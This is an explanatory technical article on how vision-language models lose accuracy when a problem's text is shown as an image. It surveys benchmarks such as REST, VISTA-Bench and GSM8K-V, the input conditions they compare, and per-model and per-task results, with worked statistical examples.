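# Reasoning accuracy when the text of a problem is shown as an image

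## What changes when the words of a problem are shown as an image?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as typed text. People use these models on photographs, charts, screenshots and scanned pages, many of which contain writing. Researchers can test how the format affects a model by giving it the same problem twice, once as typed text and once as a rendered-text image, which is a picture containing only the problem's words and symbols. Models often do worse with the picture. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured drops in accuracy that ranged from nothing to more than 60 percentage points, depending on the model and the task.

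The text-image gap is a model's accuracy on problems given as text minus its accuracy on the same problems shown as images of that text, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model does better with text.

### One problem along two routes

Take a short arithmetic problem:

> A baker fills 6 trays with 18 rolls each. She sells 75 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?

Six times 18 is 108, and 108 minus 75 leaves 33.

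When the problem is typed text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, mostly whole words, digits and punctuation marks. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a stored vector called an embedding. The problem's 98 characters become roughly 25 to 30 tokens, depending on how the tokenizer treats digits and spaces. The word "rolls" gets the same starting vector each time it follows a space, whatever typeface the user sees.

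The picture takes longer to get there. First a program draws the words, usually in black on a white canvas; Sun and colleagues used a canvas of 1280 by 720 pixels. The model's software cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A vision encoder, a separate network trained on images, computes a vector for each patch, and a projector converts those vectors to the width of the language model's own embeddings. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba that many of these studies use, the projector also merges every 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The results are visual tokens. They join the same sequence as any typed words, and the same language model processes both. (Qwen3-VL also passes features from several depths of the encoder into later layers of the language model, so not everything enters at the start.)

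The encoder computes the vectors for visual tokens from pixels instead of looking them up in a table, so they change with the typeface, the size of the letters and where the patch grid falls. Each Qwen3-VL token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which may hold a short word in small type, half of a large letter, or blank canvas. The "18" in the baker's problem may sit inside one square or straddle two.

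In most current models, the size of the image determines the number of visual tokens, regardless of how much text it contains. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for long rendered documents, gives the number as height times width in pixels, divided by 1,024 for Qwen3-VL and by 784 for the older Qwen2.5-VL. Google's Gemma 3 instead takes images of 896 by 896 pixels and reduces each one to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

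| Form of the baker's problem | Calculation | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | words, digits and punctuation | 25–30 |
| 1280 × 720 image, Qwen3-VL | 921,600 ÷ 1,024 | 900 |
| 1280 × 720 image, Qwen2.5-VL | 921,600 ÷ 784 | 1,180 |
| One image, Gemma 3 | fixed | 256 |
| Image cropped to 512 × 128, Qwen3-VL | 65,536 ÷ 1,024 | 64 |

Most of the 900 tokens in the second row represent white space. Sun and colleagues found that, on grade-school word problems, image input required between 1.56 and 13.65 times as much computation as text before the model started to answer, depending on the model. Their problems are generally longer than the baker problem and include a formatting instruction, which narrows the ratio.

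Densely printed pages can take fewer tokens as images than as text. Ge (2026), in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, rendered articles of about 5,900 text tokens as images for the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The images needed about half as many tokens as the text at a font size of 20 pixels, and almost the same number at 28 pixels.

### Why the words have to match

Before a model can reason about a geometry diagram or a chart, it must interpret the picture, for example by working out which angle is the right angle or which bar belongs to which month. When a model fails on such a problem, the fault may lie in perception, in connecting the picture to the question, or in the mathematics. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, object to existing visual benchmarks for this reason and render text problems as images instead. A picture of the baker's problem adds nothing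 to interpret, because once the model has recognised the characters, it has the same problem it would have received as text. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) also relies on image and text carrying the same information when it pairs typed mathematics problems with rendered ones.

When the text of a problem is shown as an image, accuracy can depend on how legible the image is, on the encoder and projector, and on what the model learned in training about how to respond to pictures. If accuracy is lower than when the same problem is given as text, at least one of these is responsible, but further tests are needed to find out which.

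Keeping the words identical also takes care. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) dropped questions that contain LaTeX, the markup language for formulas, because one formula has several correct transcriptions. Ge left out code because the rendering program collapsed the spaces that indent it. The prompts can also differ. In a multiple-choice example that Sun and colleagues print, the text version opens by asking for only the letter of the answer, and the image version lacks that line. If the line had any effect, it would probably shorten the answers to the text version.

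*GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) looks similar but tests whether models can solve problems drawn as scenes rather than written out. Yuan and colleagues used an image generator to turn 1,319 grade-school word problems into 5,343 scenes, about four per problem. The baker's problem, for example, might show six trays of rolls, then customers leaving with full bags under a clock. The model has to count the rolls, infer a sale from the change between scenes, and ignore objects added as distractions. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 59.06 percent on the scenes and 95.68 percent on the text. People scored 91.15 percent on the scenes.

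The two versions, which Yuan and colleagues call semantically equivalent, require the same arithmetic, but the scenes replace written numbers with things to count and infer. The difference of almost 37 points therefore combines the accuracy lost by switching from text to image input with the accuracy lost by having to interpret a picture story. People got nearly 9 percent of these grade-school problems wrong, which suggests that redrawing the problems made some of them harder.

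### The input conditions

Studies of rendered text compare up to four main conditions, but the names for these conditions vary between studies. Two studies that both report "image" accuracy may therefore have given their models different inputs. In some studies the image contains the whole prompt, including the instruction (such as "think step by step"), while in others the image contains only the problem, and the instruction is given as typed text.

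In the transcript condition, a researcher first asks the model only to copy out the words in the image, a task known as optical character recognition (OCR). The researcher then gives the model its own transcript as typed text, without the image, and asks for the answer. Shi (2026) builds a whole study on this condition in *VLMs Read Aloud*.

| Condition | What the model receives | Name in the studies |
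|---|---|---|
| Text | Typed problem and typed instruction | Pure Text (Sun and colleagues); text input (Lau and colleagues) |
| Image | A picture with both problem and instruction | Pure Image (Sun and colleagues) |
| Image with typed instruction | A picture of the problem, plus a typed instruction | Instr.+Image (Sun and colleagues); visual input (Lau and colleagues) |
| Transcript | The model's own transcript as text, no picture | OCR-2P (Sun and colleagues); extracted text (Lau and colleagues) |

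The table omits two variants. Sun and colleagues also asked models to transcribe and solve the problem in a single response with the image still present, which doesn't separate reading from solving. Van Sprang and colleagues added a mixed format that shows part of a problem as an image and the rest as typed text, for example the background as an image and the question as text.

Lau and colleagues use the transcript to divide the gap into two parts:

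text accuracy − image accuracy = (text accuracy − transcript accuracy) + (transcript accuracy − image accuracy)

Suppose a model scores 81 percent from text, 80 from its own transcripts of the images and 78 from the images themselves. Of the 3-point gap, 1 point is the drop from the original text to the transcripts, and 2 points are the drop from the transcripts to the images. The first drop can come from misread characters, but also from format changes that look harmless and happen to affect the answer. Either step can also raise the score, which makes that part of the gap negative. Shi uses a stricter version of the second part, called the read-use gap, which counts only questions whose evidence the model transcribed correctly.

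The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the character error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the transcript from the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. Suppose the model copies the baker's problem perfectly except that it writes 13 rolls instead of 18, which changes the answer from 33 to 3. The character error rate is only 1.0 percent, because there is one substitution in 98 characters. The word error rate, which counts words instead of characters, is 5 percent, because one word in 20 is wrong.

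If a transcript has every character right but starts with "Here is the text:", those 18 extra characters, counting the space after the colon, raise the character error rate to 18 percent without affecting the answer. The error rate weighs all characters equally, even though some matter more to the answer than others. Van Sprang and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by limiting their main comparison to questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed without error. This check would miss a lost minus sign, but they found negligible differences when they included mathematical symbols.

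### What a small gap can hide

Each problem has four possible outcomes: right from both inputs (D11), right from text only (D10), right from the image only (D01), or wrong from both (D00). Lau and colleagues use these labels, where the first digit stands for text and the second for the image. The counts below are invented, for two models on the same 1,000 problems.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
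|---|---|---|
| Right from both (D11) | 700 | 780 |
| Right from text only (D10) | 110 | 30 |
| Right from image only (D01) | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong from both (D00) | 110 | 190 |
| Accuracy from text | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy from image | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Both models have a text-image gap of 3 points. For Model B, showing the problems as images turns 30 right answers wrong and changes no other results. For Model A, it changes the results on 190 problems, almost a fifth of the set, but most of the changes cancel out. The data support Model B's gap more firmly, because the standard error of the gap depends on how many results change. It is roughly the square root of that number, divided by the total number of problems, which gives 1.4 points for Model A and 0.5 for Model B.

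The image doesn't cause every switch between a right and a wrong answer. Many models generate text partly at random, so the same model can get a problem right on one run and wrong on the next from identical typed text. Repeated runs on the text version show how much switching to expect without the image.

Real models can resemble Model A. Van Sprang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four sets of questions. Its accuracy with text was within 2.3 percentage points of its accuracy with images on every set. But on average across the four sets, it gave the same answer in all three formats (text, image and mixed) on only 64.6 percent of questions, even though the count excluded every question with a transcription error.

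Many papers call the accuracy difference a "modality gap", but Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already used the phrase in *Mind the Gap* for a separation between image vectors and text vectors. Models such as CLIP have one encoder for images and another for captions, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together in a shared space. Even after training, the image vectors and the text vectors occupy separate regions. *Mind the Gap* attributes this separation to the random starting state of the two encoders and to the training objective, which preserves it. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still uses the phrase in this sense. The distance between vectors and the difference in accuracy are separate measurements, and whether one explains the other has to be tested.

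### Models and benchmarks

Results on rendered text depend on whether a model writes out its reasoning, so instruction-tuned models and thinking models need to be considered separately. An instruction-tuned model is trained to follow instructions and answers without a separate thinking phase, though it can still work in steps, especially if the prompt asks for them. A thinking model is trained to write a long reasoning trace before its answer. Some model families include both types, such as Qwen3-VL, which has Instruct and Thinking editions. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) explains that the prompt for the Thinking edition contains a marker that opens a trace, so the model always produces one. In the tests of *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026), all 2,343 outputs from Thinking editions contained reasoning text, while the outputs from Instruct editions did not.

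The editions are separately trained models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of thinking. Shi lists the two types separately because a thinking model can copy words from the image into its trace before it answers, which makes its image condition partly resemble the transcript condition.

Seven text benchmarks supply most of the problems that researchers render:

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps.
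- MATH-500: 500 competition mathematics problems, many with formulas.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, from law to physics.
- ARC: grade-school science questions, usually from the harder "Challenge" set.
- GPQA: 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with a stricter subset of 198 called Diamond.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard): logic puzzles and other reasoning tasks on which earlier language models did poorly.
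- HumanEval: 164 short Python programming tasks, which hidden tests score by running the code.

### Where the comparison came from

The first work in this line was meant to replace text tokens altogether, because ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary that covers many of the world's scripts badly. In *Language Modelling with Pixels*, Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022) trained a model called PIXEL that has no vocabulary. They rendered English text as a strip of 16-by-16-pixel patches, hid a quarter of the patches, and trained the model to reconstruct the hidden pixels. They then compared it with BERT, a text model trained on nearly the same material. At labelling parts of speech in Coptic, whose script neither model had seen in training, PIXEL reached 96.0 percent and BERT 26.5. In English, BERT was slightly ahead, 97.2 to 96.7. Because PIXEL reads only images and BERT only tokens,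 the comparison could not show how much accuracy a single model loses when it reads the same text as an image.

*Text as Images* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing rendered text alone, though its images still included photographs. It took eight benchmarks of questions about pictures and moved each typed question into the picture, below the photograph. The accuracy of open models of the time fell sharply. On one set of questions, Qwen-VL-Chat fell from 56.6 percent to 0.01, and adding a typed request to answer the question in the image brought it back to 30.75. Part of the failure therefore had little to do with reading and arose because the model did not treat the printed words as a request. This is a good reason to separate results for the image alone from results for the image with a typed instruction.

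In *Omni×R*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested images that contained only words, with no photographs. They drew 1,400 questions from a harder version of MMLU and presented each one as text, as a plain picture of the words, as speech and as a video that shows the text a few words at a time. Every model they tested did worse on the picture than on the text, though they had expected equal results. They also had models extract the text first and then answer from it, an early form of the transcript condition, and all seven models improved on images. A few months later, *PixelWorld* (2025) rendered text, tables and code as pixels. Models stayed as accurate on tasks about the meaning of sentences and paragraphs but lost accuracy on mathematics, logic and program repair.

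Interest grew sharply in October 2025 because of the price of tokens. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) proposed storing long text as images, because a densely printed page can take fewer visual tokens than text tokens. Their encoder cuts a 1024-by-1024-pixel page into 4,096 patches and compresses them to 256 visual tokens. The model recovered the text with about 97 percent precision when the text had up to ten times as many tokens as the image, and with about 60 percent at twenty times. *Glyph* (2025), a model trained to work from long rendered documents, appeared the same month. By late 2026, Ge could list follow-up work on code, tables and the session histories of software agents.

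Some of DeepSeek-OCR's precision came from guessing words from context. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, garbled the text so that context no longer helped, and the model's accuracy fell from about 90 percent to 20 percent. In light of the DeepSeek-OCR result, Van Sprang and colleagues asked whether a model that reads text correctly from an image also reasons about it as well as it does about typed text. They tested 15 models, and none gave consistent answers across the formats.

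## How much accuracy do models lose?

Van Sprang and colleagues built their test, REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), with questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM-Symbolic, which fills GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. They also generated 150 algebra puzzles that no model could have seen in training. A puzzle might include the equation 2A + B = 15 and ask for the value of 3B − A + 2C. Each model answered every question as text, as an image and in the mixed format, with a prompt to think step by step. The main results leave out questions that the model transcribed wrongly. Van Sprang and colleagues ran the closed models with thinking off or at its minimum, so the results apply to models that answer without a long reasoning trace.

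### Consistency and accuracy in REST

REST reports three measures besides accuracy:

- Consistency (the Render-Equivalence Rate) is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer in all three forms, whether or not the answer is right.
- Coverage (Max Modal Coverage) is the share of questions the model solves in at least one form.
- The failure rate (Cross-Modality Failure Rate) starts from the questions the model solves in at least one form, and is the share of them that it misses in another.

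Suppose a model answers five multiple-choice questions as follows.

| Question | Right answer | From text | From image | From mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | C | C | A | C |
| 3 | D | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | B | A | D |
| 5 | B | C | D | A |

The model gives the same answer in every form of questions 1 and 3, so its consistency is 40 percent. Question 3 counts even though the answer is wrong. The model solves questions 1, 2 and 4 in at least one form, for a coverage of 60 percent. It misses two of those three in another form, so its failure rate is 67 percent. It gets two questions right from text and two from images, so its text-image gap is zero.

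Among the 15 models, consistency ranged from 6.6 percent for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7 percent for GPT-5-mini, and the failure rate ranged from 98.0 to 8.7 percent. Differences in accuracy were much smaller for most models.

| Model | Consistency, all four sets | MMLU, text | MMLU, image | GSM-Symbolic, text | GSM-Symbolic, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 95.1 | 94.1 |
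| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 84.4 | 77.0 | 91.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 50.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 19.4 | 61.1 | 32.5 | 66.9 | 48.3 |

On MMLU, the 15 models lose an average of 6.1 points of accuracy when problems are shown as images instead of text. The median loss is 4.2 points, and Phi-3.5's loss of 28.6 points raises the average. Three models do better with images, but by no more than 0.3 points.

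The lowest consistency scores are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny got zero on the algebra puzzles because it transcribed none of them correctly and copied the sample answer from the prompt. On MMLU its consistency was 2.3 percent, although three random guesses among four options would agree about 6 percent of the time. The prompts may be partly responsible. The sample answer is A in the text prompt, C in the image prompt and B in the mixed prompt, so a model that copies the sample will give three different answers.

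Consistency also depends on how hard the questions are. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was 87.6 percent consistent on ARC but only 13.3 percent on the algebra puzzles. It solved 42.7 percent of those puzzles from text, 34.7 percent from the mixed form and 49.3 percent from images. A model that gets most puzzles wrong will rarely give the same wrong number three times. If its successes in the three forms were independent, it would solve about 7 percent of the puzzles in all three. The 13.3 percent is higher than that, but most of the drop from ARC probably comes from the difficulty of the puzzles.

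### How consistent is a model with text alone?

REST ran each question once in each form, with slightly different instructions, so its consistency scores reflect random variation and differences in wording as well as the effect of the image. Van Sprang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero where they could, but GPT-5-mini doesn't offer that setting.

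Results can vary between runs even on a simple copying task. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 images exactly on one run and all 170 when given the same images again.

Random variation doesn't bias the text-image gap, because on average it changes both accuracies equally. But it always lowers consistency and raises the failure rate. To correct for this, researchers could give each model three differently worded text prompts per question and measure how often all three answers agree. If GPT-5-mini's answers agreed on 94 percent of questions, the change of format would account for only about 3 points of the shortfall in its REST score of 90.7 percent. If they agreed on 99 percent, it would account for about 8.

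Coverage has a similar problem because it gives the model three attempts at each question. Phi-4 solved 76.5 percent of GSM-Symbolic questions from text and 85.9 percent in at least one form. Van Sprang and colleagues describe the difference as untapped potential, but three independent attempts at Phi-4's accuracies would solve 95 percent of the questions at least once. A user also can't tell in advance which form will give the right answer.

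When a question is shown partly as text and partly as an image, swapping the two parts can affect accuracy as much as turning text into an image. Van Sprang and colleagues tested this swap on four models and found that accuracy changed by up to 5.7 points. No arrangement was better for all four.

### VISTA-Bench

The strongest models tested in REST are small or older. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models, including larger and more recent ones, on 1,500 questions, nearly all of them multiple choice.

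In 1,000 of the questions, a separate picture, such as a photograph or diagram, accompanies the text. The picture stays the same in both conditions, and only the question changes from typed text to an image. The other 500 questions come from MMLU and have no picture, so the only visual input is the question itself in the image condition. This makes them a cleaner test of how showing text as an image affects accuracy. When a question includes a picture, the model needs its vision encoder even in the text condition, and if it misunderstands the picture, it will probably fail in both conditions. The picture may also hint at the answer when the model misreads the question.

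| Model | All items: text | All items: image | Gap | Text-only items: text | Text-only items: image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.6 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6 | 75.5 | 4.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 0.6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9 | 58.2 | 13.7 | 82.0 | 65.2 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 | 83.2 | 70.2 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 67.2 | 64.1 | 3.1 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 2.0 |
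| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9 | 61.6 | 0.3 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 1.4 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5 | 28.5 | 31.0 | 69.2 | 28.6 | 40.6 |

Across 18 representative models, the gap averaged 15.2 points on the text-only questions and 10.5 on the questions with pictures. Liu and colleagues think the pictures give the models context that makes up for some of the loss. This is plausible, but the two groups of questions also come from different benchmarks and cover different subjects, which could explain part of the difference.

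When questions are shown as images, NEO-9B-SFT's accuracy is close to the 26 percent that random guessing would give on the multiple-choice questions. The model apparently gets almost no useful information from the rendered questions, even when a picture accompanies them.

MiMo-VL-7B-RL's overall gap of 0.3 points is a difference of four or five questions. If the image changed the result on 150 of the 1,500 questions, the standard error would be 0.8 points, too large to distinguish this gap from zero or from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.6. Although MiMo's overall gap was small, it scored 1.4 points higher on perception questions and 3.0 points lower on reasoning questions when it read the questions from images.

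The choice of questions can change which of two models appears to lose more. On a subset of 500 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 11.8 points and InternVL3.5-8B lost 3.8. On all 1,500, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.8 and InternVL3.5-8B lost 9.1. A difference of a few points between models on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one loses more than the other.

Some of the loss comes from how Liu and colleagues rendered the text. They mixed fonts and sizes, with 562 items in 9-point type and 479 in a brush script that imitates handwriting. Models that read clean text well may still lose accuracy on these items.

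### Models from 2026

Lau and colleagues tested three models released in 2026 on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. They showed the problems as black text on a white background and averaged each score over three runs.

| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
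| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 77.8 |

The newer models lost an average of 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on GPQA Diamond. Four smaller and mostly older models had lost an average of 7.2 points on MATH-500, so the newer models appear to have closed much of the gap there. But they also made few errors on MATH-500 to begin with, so a small loss in points was a large relative increase in errors. Their average error rate rose from 3.5 percent with text to 6.0 percent with images, an increase of more than 70 percent. The error rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the four smaller models, rose by only 19 percent, from 24.5 to 29.1 percent.

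Accuracy has more room to fall on GPQA Diamond, but the benchmark has only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 82.0 to 77.8 percent, a net loss of about eight correct answers per run. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong.

If eight answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the 4.2-point gap would be clearly distinguishable from chance. If 14 answers got worse and six got better, the net loss would still be eight questions, but the standard error would be about 2.3 points and a 95 percent interval would include zero. Gemma 4's loss of 10.1 points, or 20 questions, is much more certain, and would be distinguishable from zero even if 100 of the 198 answers had switched between right and wrong.

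Lau and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points for the GPQA scores. These measure how much the score varied when a model answered the same 198 questions three times, and don't include the larger uncertainty from having only 198 questions. All three models did worse from images on both benchmarks, which gives some support for a real drop in accuracy, but they answered the same questions, so their results aren't fully independent.

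The tests also limited each response to 2,048 tokens. A model can need more than that to work through a graduate-level science question, and a response that stops before giving a final answer counts as wrong. If image input changes how often this happens, the limit affects the gap between text and image scores. Lau and colleagues report that response length doesn't explain their MATH-500 results, but the limit could be a more serious problem on GPQA. Even if it doesn't affect the gap, these scores may understate what the models can do with a higher limit.

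Shi tested newer models in October 2026 but measured only the read-use gap, using evidence from long documents. GPT-6.1 scored 3.6 points lower when working from images than from its own transcripts, and Gemini 4 showed no gap. The test had 90 questions, so GPT-6.1 lost no more than three of them to the gap.

Gemini 4 did lose accuracy in a larger test with very small text. It answered 75.7 percent of 600 questions correctly when whole documents were drawn so small that the letters were about 6 pixels tall. Its score rose to 82.3 percent when Shi gave it passages that Qwen3-VL-8B had found and transcribed after enlarging the pages. Some of that gain may come from having the relevant passages picked out rather than from having them as text.

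### Do larger and more capable models lose less?

A model's size alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it loses. In Liu and colleagues' results, the gap for InternVL3.5 was 10.9 points at 2 billion parameters, 9.1 at 8 billion, 10.8 at 30 billion and 13.7 at 241 billion. For the Instruct editions of Qwen3-VL, it was 6.5 points at 2 billion, 6.7 at 8 billion and 15.9 at 30 billion.

Larger models lose more points partly because they answer more problems correctly to begin with. When the text-only items were shown as images, accuracy fell from 57.0 to 45.4 percent for the smallest InternVL3.5 model and from 82.0 to 65.2 percent for the largest. The largest model was more accurate in both conditions, but both models lost about a fifth of their text accuracy.

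Consistency barely changes with size among the larger models in REST. InternVL3 scored 78.4 percent at 14 billion parameters and 80.8 percent at 78 billion, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 84.7 percent at 32 billion and 83.7 percent at 72 billion. Shi found that the read-use gap also changed little with size, staying between 10.7 and 14.0 points across Qwen3-VL models from 2 to 32 billion parameters.

General ability predicts somewhat more. Van Sprang and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about pictures, tended to be more consistent on REST. The relationship was weak among the strongest models, at least in a version of the test with varied fonts and resolutions. Someone who chooses a model for reading scanned pages by its accuracy on typed text could also pick the wrong one. On VISTA-Bench's text-only items, GPT-5.2 beat GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking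 by 7.4 points when the questions were typed but trailed it by 3.6 points when they were shown as images.

Training a model to reason at length may reduce the loss more than making it larger. The best evidence across many models comes from Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, though their test goes beyond rendered text. They replaced words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things the words name, such as playing cards or a gas tank, and left the rest as text. Across 42 models, reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average and the others lost 25.5. Among open models without reasoning training, ten times more training compute was associated with a loss only 2.8 points smaller.

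These losses are much larger than those caused by rendered text. When Hua and colleagues replaced the same words with images of the words themselves, the gap shrank substantially, so most of the original loss came from recognising the pictured objects. They also tested the full text with added blank white images of the same size as the pictures. Accuracy stayed within 1 point of the text-only score, which suggests that extra visual tokens don't reduce accuracy much by themselves.

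VISTA-Bench gives some support to the idea that reasoning training also helps with rendered text, but there are exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an instruction-tuned model, lost only 2.7 points, while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost 6.5. Prompting a model to reason did not adequately substitute for reasoning training, at least in Hua and colleagues' picture test. Asking the model to work step by step widened the gap by about 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL Instruct model and narrowed it by about the same amount for the 8-billion-parameter one.

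## Is the loss the same for word problems, science questions, code and logic puzzles?

Sun and colleagues tested seven models on the same four sets of text problems, all rendered the same way, so their results show how the loss varies by task. Each cell below gives a model's accuracy from typed text, then its accuracy from an image containing the whole prompt.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC | GPQA |
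|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83 → 96.51 | 92.33 → 90.93 | 97.70 → 95.48 | 81.25 → 80.13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30 → 95.30 | 63.97 → 62.27 | 92.66 → 92.66 | 42.63 → 34.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07 → 94.92 | 78.34 → 73.79 | 93.09 → 90.02 | 42.41 → 43.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56 → 30.71 | 78.44 → 71.01 | 91.72 → 91.04 | 43.75 → 35.04 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01 → 42.53 | 59.83 → 33.93 | 92.24 → 90.27 | 33.71 → 32.81 |
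| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48 → 24.79 | 67.80 → 67.36 | 87.20 → 89.42 | 34.15 → 30.58 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79 → 8.11 | 37.89 → 42.76 | 84.64 → 61.77 | 31.25 → 27.23 |

### Word problems

Word problems have the largest average loss, although a typical model in this group of seven loses more on science questions. On the word problems in GSM8K, the average loss is 12.6 points but the median is zero. Qwen3-VL-8B loses 62.85 points, a net 829 of the 1,319 problems, and Sun and colleagues argue that this is because it stops writing out its working. InternVL3-8B loses 35.48 points. None of the other five models loses more than 0.15 points, and GPT-5.2 does slightly better from images. On the science questions in GPQA, six of the seven models lose something, and the average and median losses are both about 3.5 points.

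We can learn little about images from the last two rows of the GSM8K column. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solves only 19.48 percent of these grade-school problems from typed text, yet Lau and colleagues measured 63.8 percent for the same model on the much harder MATH-500. Pixtral-12B solves 3.79 percent from typed text and 55 percent from its own transcripts. The prompt or the answer format probably lowered both models' scores, and a model that scores near zero from text can't score much lower from images.

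The Qwen3-VL family lost much less accuracy on harder mathematics. *VisTIRA* (2026) used 814 problems from the NuminaMath collection. The 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 86.46 to 84.26 percent and the 4-billion one's from 90.66 to 89.59, net losses of about 18 and 9 problems. Lau and colleagues found a loss of 4.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B itself on MATH-500. The mathematics alone can't explain a 63-point loss on grade-school arithmetic in one study when models in another lost fewer than 5 points on competition problems.

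*VisTIRA* also reports losses of 5.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 6.0 for GPT-5 on about 5,000 NuminaMath problems, and attributes the smaller Qwen3-VL losses to better vision encoders. I would be wary of that comparison because the 2-billion-parameter model outscores GPT-5 by 6.5 points on typed text. Using a random subset of the same problems is unlikely to explain that gap, so the test conditions probably differed.

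The placement of the instruction can matter more than the task. When Sun and colleagues moved the instruction from the image into typed text and left the GSM8K problem as a picture, accuracy fell from 94.92 to 4.47 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 96.51 to 85.14 percent for GPT-5.2, but rose from 30.71 to 39.58 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95 percent of the problems when everything was in the image, so it can evidently read them. Its fall to 4.47 percent must have another cause.

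### Science and general knowledge

Losses on MMLU, ARC and GPQA are mostly below 9 points, with two exceptions. InternVL3-8B loses 25.90 points on MMLU, which leaves it not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. But when the instruction is typed and the same questions are still shown as images, it scores 69.09 percent, higher than its 59.83 percent from text. Pixtral-12B loses 22.87 points on ARC, and a typed instruction recovers about 9 of them.

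Small losses on GPQA can be misleading because most of these models start close to guessing. Sun and colleagues describe their set as the 198-question Diamond subset, but the scores fit the full set of 448 (81.25 percent is exactly 364 of 448, and no whole number of questions out of 198 gives it). With four options per question, a fairer measure is the share of a model's accuracy above 25 percent that disappears:

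(text accuracy − image accuracy) ÷ (text accuracy − 25)

By this measure, Qwen3-VL-8B loses 1 percent of its advantage over guessing on ARC, 14 percent on MMLU and 46 percent on GPQA. InternVL3.5-8B loses nothing on ARC, 4 percent on MMLU and 46 percent on GPQA. Both models lose more on harder science questions. GPT-5.2 loses only 2 or 3 percent on each set, though the ARC figure is uncertain because the appendix gives its text score as 96.25 instead of 97.70. Qwen2.5-VL-32B does slightly better on GPQA from images than from text.

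### Code

In HumanEval, the model completes a Python function from its first line and a description of what it should do. Four of the seven models write more working functions from an image than from text.

| Model | Text | Image | Own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.24 | 89.02 | 86.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.22 | 82.93 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.51 | 85.98 | 82.32 |
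| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.15 | 65.24 | 64.02 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56.71 | 45.12 | 0.00 |
| Pixtral-12B | 39.02 | 47.56 | 0.00 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, and each model had one attempt at each. Qwen3-VL-8B's gain of 6.7 points amounts to 11 problems. If 31 results changed in either direction, the standard error would be 3.4 points, and the gain would be barely distinguishable from chance. Many failures also had little to do with programming. Sun and colleagues classified 36.3 percent of the HumanEval errors they examined as incomplete responses and 24.5 percent as format errors.

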